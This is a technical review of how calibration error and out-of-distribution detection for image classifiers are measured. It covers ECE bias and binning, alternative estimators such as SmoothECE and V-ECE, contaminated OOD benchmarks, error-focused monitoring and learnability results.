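Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, constructed an extreme example. A model gives 450 labels with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 labels with confidence 0.58, all right. With ten bins, all 1,000 labels fall between 0.5 and 0.6. Mean confidence there is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is only 0.003. With 15 bins, a boundary at 0.533 separates the two groups, and

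$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.45 \times 0.52 + 0.55 \times 0.42 = 0.465 .$$

The ten-bin figure is low because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside the bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error. This holds because $|a + b| \le |a| + |b|$, so merging two bins can lower the total but never raise it.

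They also looked for hidden error in a real network, a VGG16 they had recalibrated on ImageNet. On 25,000 test images, the calibration error was about 2% with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. (They measured the error as the root mean square of the gaps, but found the same pattern with ECE.) Finer bins hold fewer images, which adds noise, so part of the increase may not be real.

The choice of bins can also change which method looks best. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 with 32 versions of the calibration error. Temperature scaling came first under ordinary ECE, which uses equal-width bins, but fifth when they switched to equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions.

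### Why a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and its probabilities for 1,000 images are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each of 15 bins holds about 67 images. In a bin with mean probability $p$, the share of positive images varies by chance around $p$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/67}$. For the middle bin this is 0.061. The average size of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations, so the measured gap in the middle bin will average about 0.05, although the true gap is zero.

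ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. The average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over all $p$ from 0 to 1 is $\pi/8$. For $M$ bins and $n$ images, the expected result is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{8} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{M}{n}} \approx 0.31\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}} ,$$

which is 0.038 for 15 bins and 1,000 images. With 100 bins it would be about 0.10. With 15 bins and 10,000 images, it would be 0.012.

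That last figure is close to the 1.3% that Guo and colleagues reported for their ResNet on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, on a test set of 10,000 images. The network's confidences were not spread evenly, so the noise in its ECE would be somewhat different. Noise can't explain the fall from 16.5%, but it could easily explain differences of a few tenths of a point between corrections.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias for realistic models. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, then simulated datasets from those curves, so they knew the true error. ECE was most inflated when the model was perfectly calibrated, which is a problem when comparing good corrections, because the remaining differences between them are small. When they used ECE to choose among histogram binning, temperature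 scaling and isotonic regression, they chose the best method for only three of the ten classifiers.

The bias also matters when a network is trained to reduce its own calibration error, because that error is usually estimated from a small batch of images at each step. Roelofs and colleagues warn that simple estimates from fewer than roughly 1,000 images may be too unreliable for such training.

### A tiny change in the model can change ECE by almost one half

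More images would reduce the noise, but they would not stop the true calibration error from jumping when a model's probabilities barely change. Suppose half the images are positive and a model gives every image a probability of 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, so its error is 0. If it instead gives 0.51 to the positive images and 0.49 to the negative ones, its error rises to 0.49, because every image given 0.51 is positive and every image given 0.49 is negative. The error approaches 0.5 as these two probabilities move closer to 0.5.

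*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show that the error is discontinuous and that its binned version depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With 15 equal-width bins, both groups fall in the middle bin and the result is 0. With 10 bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the result is 0.49. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly where such jumps occur.

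Estimating a network's accuracy at one exact probability requires several images with that probability, but real networks rarely give two images exactly the same one. So without further assumptions, no method can reliably estimate the true calibration error from a finite sample.

### Better bins, corrected estimates and tests

Equal-mass bins are the easiest improvement. Confidences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are mostly close to 1, so equal-width bins put most images in the top bin and leave so few in the others that their estimates are noisy. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins reduced bias for every binned estimator they tested. Nixon and colleagues found that they also make rankings less sensitive to the number of bins. However, an equal-mass bin can become very wide where predictions are sparse.

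Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the number of bins. It adds equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They reasoned that accuracy should rise with confidence in any sensible model, so a dip is probably noise. This estimator identified the best correction for seven of the ten classifiers.

A debiased estimator instead subtracts the noise that chance alone would produce. The version that Kumar and colleagues studied, which came from meteorology, estimates the mean squared gap:

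$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\bar{p}_m - \bar{y}_m)^2 - \frac{\bar{y}_m(1-\bar{y}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ images, with mean probability $\bar{p}_m$ and a share $\bar{y}_m$ of positives. In the middle bin of the earlier example, chance produces an average squared gap of about 0.0038, and the second term subtracts about the same amount. The number of images needed for a given precision then grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number itself. This correction removes noise but can't recover gaps that cancel inside a bin.

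Kumar and colleagues avoid the cancellation by changing the model's output. Their recalibration method fits a smooth correction, sorts the corrected probabilities into bins and gives every image in a bin the bin's average. The predictions lose some detail, but the model then has only a few possible outputs, so an analyst can measure its calibration error directly.

Another option is to test whether the data are compatible with perfect calibration. The analyst keeps the model's probabilities, draws artificial labels from them many times and computes ECE each time. These simulated values show how large ECE can be by chance when calibration is perfect. For the even spread of 1,000 probabilities, about one simulated value in 20 would exceed 0.05, so an observed ECE of 0.04 is no evidence of miscalibration.

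It would not be evidence of good calibration either. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a true calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 images, and with fewer than 500 images the error had to exceed 10% to be detected. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* that tests against perfect calibration are not designed to compare two poorly calibrated models.

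### Distance from calibration and SmoothECE

Błasiok and colleagues proposed replacing the discontinuous error with a distance. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change to the model's probabilities that would make it perfectly calibrated:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) = \inf_{g \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(X) - g(X)| .$$

The model that gives 0.49 and 0.51 is about 0.01 from calibration, because changing both values to 0.5 makes it calibrated. An analyst who has only probabilities and labels can't compute this distance exactly, but some measures bound it from above and below. If someone must use binned ECE, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting the bin boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. That gives an upper bound on the distance, but with 15 bins the added width is almost 0.07, so the bound is too loose for a well-calibrated model.

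Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replaced the bins with a sliding average. At each point $t$ between 0 and 1, SmoothECE averages the differences between outcome and probability, giving more weight to images with probabilities near $t$:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[K_\sigma(t, f)\,(y - f)\big]\Big|\,dt$$

where $K_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped weight of width $\sigma$, adjusted at the ends of the interval. A wider bell gives a lower value. SmoothECE uses the one width at which the result equals the width itself, so the analyst has nothing to tune. The result always lies between $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{dCE}$ and $2\sqrt{\mathrm{dCE}}$.

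Their software also draws a smooth reliability diagram, with line thickness showing how many predictions lie at each probability. Ordinary bins can still be better for a model with only a few possible outputs, such as one that forecasts rain in multiples of 10%.

A small distance from calibration does not guarantee good decisions, however. Suppose the model gives 0.49 to positive images and 0.51 to negative ones. It is still only about 0.01 from calibration, but a system that acts whenever the probability is at least 0.5 will be wrong every time. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give a similar example and propose the cutoff calibration error as a compromise:

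$$\sup_{I} \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \in I\}\big]\Big|$$

where $I$ ranges over all intervals of probability. To estimate it, sort the images by probability and keep a running total of outcome minus probability. The highest total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero and dividing by the number of images, is the estimate. No bins are needed.

If the cutoff error is $\delta$, acting on the model's probabilities at any threshold gives a loss at most $2\delta$ higher than acting on the best correction that preserves their order. The loss is the share of false alarms times the threshold, plus the share of misses times one minus the threshold. True calibration error gives a stronger guarantee that also covers corrections that change the order, but it can't be estimated reliably. The table compares the measures on three models, with half the images positive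 and unlimited data.

| Probability for positive and negative images | Right decisions at 0.5 | True calibration error | Distance from calibration | SmoothECE | Cutoff error | Halved Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | all | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.245 | 0.240 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | none | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.255 | 0.260 |

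### Upper and lower bounds from 2025 and 2026

Certifying a model requires an upper bound on its calibration error. Ciosek and colleagues obtain one for two-class models by adding a little random noise to each probability. This forces the true frequency to change smoothly with the reported probability, which makes estimation possible. Noise of about 0.016 hardly affected AUROC in three tests, one of which used a vision transformer on CIFAR images. But certifying the error to within 0.01 to 0.02 took about 10 million labelled examples, far more than most image test sets contain.

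Ordinary ECE did very well on three of the four artificial problems. On the fourth, its error stayed large regardless of the amount of data, and an analyst who didn't know the true value could not have detected this.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides a lower bound instead. It fits a recalibration function on part of the labelled data and uses it on the rest only to decide whether each probability is too high or too low. If the function would lower a probability, the method records the probability minus the outcome, and if it would raise the probability, the method records the outcome minus the probability. The estimate is the average of these differences. For instance, if labels with confidence 0.9 are right 80% of the time and the function lowers that confidence, they contribute an average of 0.1.

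If the function gives the wrong direction, the contribution is negative. A poor function can therefore only lower the expected estimate, and for a perfectly calibrated model the expected value is zero. The same method can measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class models, using artificial labels so that they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. The typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true error. ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, an older method, was about as accurate for two classes, so it is still a reasonable choice there.

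V-ECE had a clearer advantage when the whole probability vector had to be calibrated. Lane describes an estimator for this stricter property that smooths over all the probabilities at once, but it overestimated the error in 99% of trials in Berta and colleagues' tests. V-ECE typically recovered 72% of the true error. All the tests used models for tabular data, so the results may differ for image classifiers.

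### Calibrated but useless

Like the forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day, the model that gives every image 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a positive image from a negative one. A proper score shows what is missing. Write $C$ for the true frequency of positives among images with the same probability $f$. The expected halved Brier score is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - C)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[C(1 - C)\big].$$

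The first term is the calibration loss and the second is the refinement loss. The decomposition comes from writing $f - Y$ as $(f - C) + (C - Y)$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because $Y$ averages to $C$ among images with the same $f$.

For the constant model, $C$ is always 0.5, so the calibration loss is 0 and the refinement loss is 0.25. For the model that gives 0.51 to positive images and 0.49 to negative ones, $C$ is 1 for the positive images and 0 for the negative ones, so the refinement loss is 0 and the calibration loss is 0.24. The models' total scores are almost equal, as they should be, since their probabilities differ by only 0.01. But recalibration could reduce the second model's score to 0, while it could not improve the first's.

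An analyst can therefore get a low ECE by discarding information, for instance by replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) guards against this by plotting calibration together with sharpness, which measures how well the predictions separate outcomes. Histogram binning and isotonic regression were much harder to compare using SmoothECE diagrams, which omit sharpness.

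### Opposite errors in different classes and groups

Top-label ECE ignores the probabilities of every class but the predicted one, and it pools predictions across labels. Nixon and colleagues instead computed the error separately for each class and averaged it. On CIFAR-10, histogram binning cut ordinary ECE from 2.4% to 0.7%, but the class-by-class version fell only from 3.0% to 2.1%. On ImageNet, ordinary ECE fell from 6.7% to 1.5% and the class-by-class version from 22.4% to 18.1%. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so much of that 18.1% is probably noise.

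Checking the full list of probabilities for every image can hide large gaps in the important ones. With 1,000 classes, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero and nearly all the gaps are tiny, so the average can still look good. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01. Kumar and colleagues let the analyst give more weight to some classes, such as an aggressive cancer that a model considers unlikely.

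Opposite errors can also cancel between groups of images, just as they can between "car" and "bicycle" labels. If labels with confidence 0.80 are right 90% of the time at one hospital and 70% at another, and each supplies half the scans, ECE is 0. A single temperature can't correct both errors, but separate temperatures could, if each scan's hospital is recorded.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a form of group fairness, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, as hospitals and age bands do. One way to write the condition is

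$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \in I\}\,\mathbf{1}\{X \in G\}\big]\Big| \le \alpha$$

for every group $G$ and every interval $I$. This is the cutoff error with a condition on the image added. Small groups get weak protection from this form: with $\alpha = 0.01$, a group that makes up 10% of the images can still have an average gap of 10 points.

Comparing ECE between groups of different sizes is risky. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread probabilities, the expected ECE with 15 bins is about 0.04 on a group of 900 images and 0.12 on a group of 100. The model would appear three times worse calibrated on the smaller group, purely because of noise. Using a debiased estimator or repeatedly drawing samples of 100 from the larger group makes the comparison fairer.

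### What a sound report of calibration states

An ECE of 0.04 means little without the sample size and the estimator. In the evenly spread example with 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model would score 0.04 on 1,000 images from noise alone, but only about 0.004 on 100,000. A sound report therefore includes the number of labelled images, the number and kind of bins or the name of the estimator, whether the ECE covers only the top label, and whether the gaps are absolute or squared.

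The report also needs an interval, usually from the bootstrap, which draws images from the test set at random with replacement, recomputes the error and repeats this many times. The bootstrap shows how much the estimate varies but does not remove its bias. An interval around ordinary ECE will usually exclude zero even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so it helps to also report the average ECE from labels simulated as if the model were perfectly calibrated. Each group that matters for the application needs its own error estimate, sample size and interval.

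Finally, the report should include a proper score such as the Brier score or log loss. Dieye, Russolillo and Niang concluded in a 2025 simulation study, which Ciosek and colleagues cite, that these scores track calibration better than binned ECE does. That result probably depends on how much the compared models differ in refinement, so it is safer to report a proper score alongside the calibration error than in place of it.

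## From 2020: whether out-of-distribution benchmarks test the right thing

Computing AUROC or FPR95 requires a set of images labelled out-of-distribution. If some of those images show familiar objects, a detector scores worse for recognising them. Researchers who checked the popular test sets found many such images. Others doubted that a deployed monitor should look for unfamiliar images at all, or that a classifier's outputs can reveal them.

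### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar images

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each dataset commonly used to test ImageNet out-of-distribution detectors and counted how many showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases.

| Test set | Contents | Images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
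| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | Classes from the larger ImageNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | Classes from the larger ImageNet | 41.6% |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that fooled a ResNet | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs, chosen by hand | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Plant species | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlapped, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the picture contained a familiar object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph labelled "sky".

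Images labelled out-of-distribution (OOD) that contain an object from an ImageNet class can make a better model score worse. One photograph showed a desert road and a pole, which is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, so the benchmark counted the photograph as a missed OOD image. A weaker ResNet recognised nothing, and the benchmark counted its low confidence as a correct detection.

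Contamination also limits how low FPR95 should go. A perfect detector whose threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images would also accept about 95% of the Places images that contain ImageNet objects, so its FPR95 on Places would be about 57%. Yet ReAct reached 33.9% on Places in its 2021 tests. If the sample of 400 is representative, ReAct must have rejected at least two fifths of the contaminated images. Some of the ImageNet objects were small or in the background, so the rejections are partly justified, but a lower FPR95 on this set is not clearly an improvement.

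When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from the Species sample, a vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance. The original sets therefore understated the advantage of the Mahalanobis distance on this network, though this example does not show that contamination reversed the ranking.

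Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and the researchers inspected every image. Detection varied widely between classes. The best combination of network and score was a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance. It wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often label as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they often label as bagels. An average over classes hides such failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each class.

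They also built 17 sets of simple artificial images that any detector should reject, but many did not. With a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every plain black, white or grey image, while MSP accepted none. A covered or broken camera could produce such images. ViM and the Mahalanobis distance each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, even though they did well on natural photographs with some of those networks.

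### New objects or a new style

A test set that contains only new objects can still differ from the training images in other ways. If all its images come from a different website, a detector may respond to that site's photographic style instead of the new objects. *ImageNet-OOD* tries to isolate semantic shift by taking new classes from the larger ImageNet collection, which was collected by the same procedure as the 1,000 training classes. It excludes broader and narrower versions of the training classes, as well as all living things, whose categories overlap in confusing ways. Manual filtering of the remaining classes left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

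They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROC in percent for seven of the scores. The first two columns compare ImageNet photographs with new classes. In the third, the familiar images are artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, such as paintings, and the new classes come from ImageNet-OOD. The last column uses the same images as the second, but the detector must flag every wrong label, including those on familiar classes.

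| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against renditions | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 65.9 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 65.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 55.0 |

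ViM's lead of 4.3 points over MSP on OpenImage-O disappears on ImageNet-OOD. Every score in the third column is below 50%, so more than half the time the detectors ranked a painting of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP made this mistake least often. The equivalent in a driving system would be rejecting a car in fog before a deer in daylight.

A test on untrained networks supports the same conclusion. A network with random weights has not learned from any images, so a detector that uses it should perform at chance. But most detection scores ranked heavily blurred photographs as unusual and noisy ones as ordinary, which suggests that the scores partly depend on simple image statistics.

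These results come from convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. On NINCO, with a vision transformer pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, the maximum logit, energy, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance all clearly beat MSP. The newer scores may therefore be worth using on some networks, but an operator can't infer this from a benchmark of a different network.

### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar images

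MSP is best in the last column of the table, although the maximum logit was slightly better at finding new classes. The maximum logit gained this advantage by ranking misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar than MSP did, not by ranking the new objects as more unusual. Under the usual OOD protocol this counts as a success, because the photographs are in-distribution, but a system that must avoid wrong labels should reject them.

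Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should detect the model's errors rather than OOD inputs. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, where the scope is the set of inputs the model labels correctly. This avoids having to define which inputs are OOD, because each predicted label is either right or wrong. For example, when they brightened CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at one setting and to 37.9% at a stronger one, but there was no obvious brightness at which the images became OOD.

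They also simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 OOD datasets with two networks each. Even where the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also mislabelled familiar images. Where the images were altered versions of familiar classes, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

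The share of missed errors depends on the mix of images, and in deployment it could be far larger. Suppose a share $\pi$ of images shows unknown objects and the classifier mislabels a share $e$ of the rest. A perfect OOD detector then catches this share of all errors:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

Suppose a detector flags every unfamiliar image but also wrongly flags 6.3% of familiar ones. If a test set has equal numbers of each, 94% of the images it flags are unfamiliar. If only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, that share falls to 1.6%.

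Some work on safety monitors has since made error detection the target. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, widens the set of inputs to accept to those on which the model is acceptably accurate. This suits a system that estimates a position, where a small error may be harmless.

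### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

A classifier that may decline to answer is doing selective prediction, also called selective classification. It gives a label when a score $g(x)$ is at least $\tau$ and otherwise rejects the image. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = P\big(g(X) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = P\big(\hat{Y} \ne Y \mid g(X) \ge \tau\big)$$

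Coverage is the share of images that get a label, and risk is the error rate among those labels. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, usually lowers risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better, depends on a classifier's accuracy as well as its ranking. For example, a classifier's labels for five images, ranked from the highest score to the lowest, might be right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting one image, then two and so on gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and AURC is their average, about 0.20. If both wrong labels were ranked last, AURC would be 0.13, the lowest possible with two errors in five. With only one error, ranked last, it would be 0.04.

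AURC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so badly calibrated scores can still produce an excellent curve, and a correction can improve calibration without changing the curve.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommend AURC for any method meant to prevent undetected errors. They object to AUROC because some methods change the classifier, and therefore which images count as errors. If a method lowered accuracy by adding mistakes that are easy to spot, its AUROC for detecting errors would rise. AURC would account for the lost accuracy.

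The researchers compared confidence scores from four research fields whose methods had rarely been tested against one another. The test images included tissue slides from new hospitals, camera-trap photographs from new locations, distorted images and new classes. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) performed best overall. In the tests on new classes, the researchers excluded misclassified images from familiar classes, so flagging those images neither helped nor hurt a method's result.

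Like AUROC, AURC averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. A clinic that can send at most 10% of its scans to a specialist needs to know the risk at 90% coverage. Jaeger and colleagues accept that some applications need such specific figures.

### Can a classifier's outputs reveal unfamiliar images?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that neither feature-based nor logit-based scores measure the probability that an image came from a different source. Feature-based scores measure distance from the training features, and logit-based scores measure uncertainty about the known labels.

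Li and colleagues' clearest example is a ResNet that learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Another score computed from the same features would have had little more information for separating them.

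A network with only three classes has to learn fewer distinctions than one with 1,000. To see how much the extra distinctions help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from OOD features, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect.

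Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, which seems too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the features better and earlier layers may hold information that the last layer has lost. Most scores also fall far below the limit on this set, an AUROC near 95%, and that gap may be the larger practical problem. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the useful directions differed between OOD sets. For one vision transformer, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images.

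Logit-based scores have a different problem, since ambiguous images also produce low confidence. When ImageNet photographs showed several known objects, these scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Li and colleagues also report chance-level results on the "striped" class of Textures, but this evidence is weaker. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that images in that class often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of the model's confident predictions may have been correct.

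The usual remedies helped less than one might hope:

- **Outlier exposure** improved detection on most new-class tests, but it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10%.
- **An extra class for "anything else"** worked when the test objects resembled the outliers used in training. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters.
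- **Epistemic uncertainty**, which ensembles approximate, shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited photographs of cars and bicycles it would vanish, although deer would still exist.

Modelling the density of the training images directly doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, if a share $\pi$ of images is unfamiliar,

$$P(\mathrm{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\mathrm{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)} .$$

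A density model estimates only $p_{\mathrm{in}}$. Suppose each image is a single number, with familiar images normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with variance 1. The values 1 and −1 are equally likely among familiar images, so a density model gives them the same score. But the ratio $p_{\mathrm{out}}/p_{\mathrm{in}}$ is 1 at the first value and 0.02 at the second. To tell them apart, a detector needs some assumption about what unfamiliar images look like.

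### What theory says can be learned

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when a detector can be learned. They use probably approximately correct learning theory, in which a problem is learnable if an algorithm with enough data will, with high probability, come close to the best possible result. They find a condition that every learnable case must meet and use it to prove that OOD detection can't be learned in several settings. They also give necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical settings.

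Learning can fail when the same picture, such as one of an empty road, can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar source. The best rule accepts the picture if nearly all deployed images come from the familiar source and rejects it if nearly all come from the unfamiliar one. The training data contain only images from the familiar source and are the same in both situations, so the algorithm cannot choose correctly in both.

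If the two sources never produce the same image, learning is possible in principle. For example, if there are $K$ equally likely familiar images, a detector that accepts only images it saw in training never accepts an unfamiliar one. After $n$ training images, it wrongly rejects about $e^{-n/K}$ of the familiar ones. With 5,000 training images, this error rate is 0.7% if $K$ is 1,000 but 99.5% if $K$ is a million. The number of training images needed to reach a given error rate grows in proportion to $K$, so no fixed number is enough for every $K$.

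Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish between uniform and non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data to suffice in every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. Under the weaker requirement, several negative results become positive, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. This is encouraging for the theory but less so for operators, who usually don't know which case applies and so can't tell how much data is enough.

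### The case for OOD benchmarks

Impossibility theorems concern guarantees, and Garov and Chaudhuri themselves observe that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice. It is also useful to detect new objects separately from other errors, because they may need a different fix. A driving system that mistakes a bicycle for a pedestrian needs a better classifier, whereas one that encounters a deer may need a new class and photographs to learn it from. *ImageNet-OOD* criticizes current scores but defends the detection of new classes for this reason. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent regulatory guidance in the US and EU also stresses the need to handle OOD inputs.

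Standard benchmarks at least make results comparable. OpenOOD, whose version 1.5 appeared in 2023, runs many detectors through the same software on the same test sets. For ImageNet, the usual division is between near OOD sets (SSB-hard and NINCO), whose classes resemble the training classes, and far OOD sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), whose classes are more distant. This separates hard cases from easy ones, and including NINCO answers part of the complaint about contamination. But the benchmark still uses SSB-hard and Textures, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 42% and 26% of the images they checked, respectively.

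*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) helps to settle the dispute over targets. The study used the OpenOOD software to measure how well each score separated correctly classified familiar images from misclassified ones, and each of those groups from OOD images. The table gives average AUROC in percent over 56 networks. GRAM, one of the scores listed, compares feature statistics from many layers with those of the training images.

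| Score | Right labels against wrong ones | Right labels against OOD | Wrong labels against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

GRAM can't tell a right label from a wrong one, but it separates familiar from unfamiliar images equally well in both groups. MSP is good at finding errors and tends to confuse misclassified familiar images with OOD ones. No score in the table does both jobs well, so a system that needs both may be better off with two monitors. (The averages include easy test sets, such as handwritten digits, and would be lower on near OOD alone.)

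### Rankings that change with the training recipe

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each of 56 networks, using eight OOD sets. The networks were all 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet, but their training recipes differed, for instance in how the images were altered or how long training lasted. More accurate classifiers tended to give better OOD detection, as many researchers had assumed, but only up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 above it, where detection declined very slightly as accuracy rose.

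The type of OOD set explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, more than either did alone. ReAct and SCALE, a later method that rescales the features, were at or near their best on the original training recipe and often much worse on others. Both rely on patterns of unusually strong features, and newer recipes change those patterns. SCALE still had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but GRAM came second with 6.5 and was more consistent. Krumpl and colleagues advise using benchmark leaders on ordinarily trained networks, and scores based on distances or feature statistics on other networks. Their main results cover only one architecture.

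*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also varied the architecture, comparing 22 scores on a convolutional network and a fine-tuned vision transformer, using four sets of training images. It grouped the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space.

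Scores based on probabilities were best at finding misclassified familiar images on both architectures. On the convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit were best for near OOD, while scores based on distances and directions in feature space were best for more distant images. On the transformer, the best scores for middle and far OOD were mostly based on residuals like the one in ViM.

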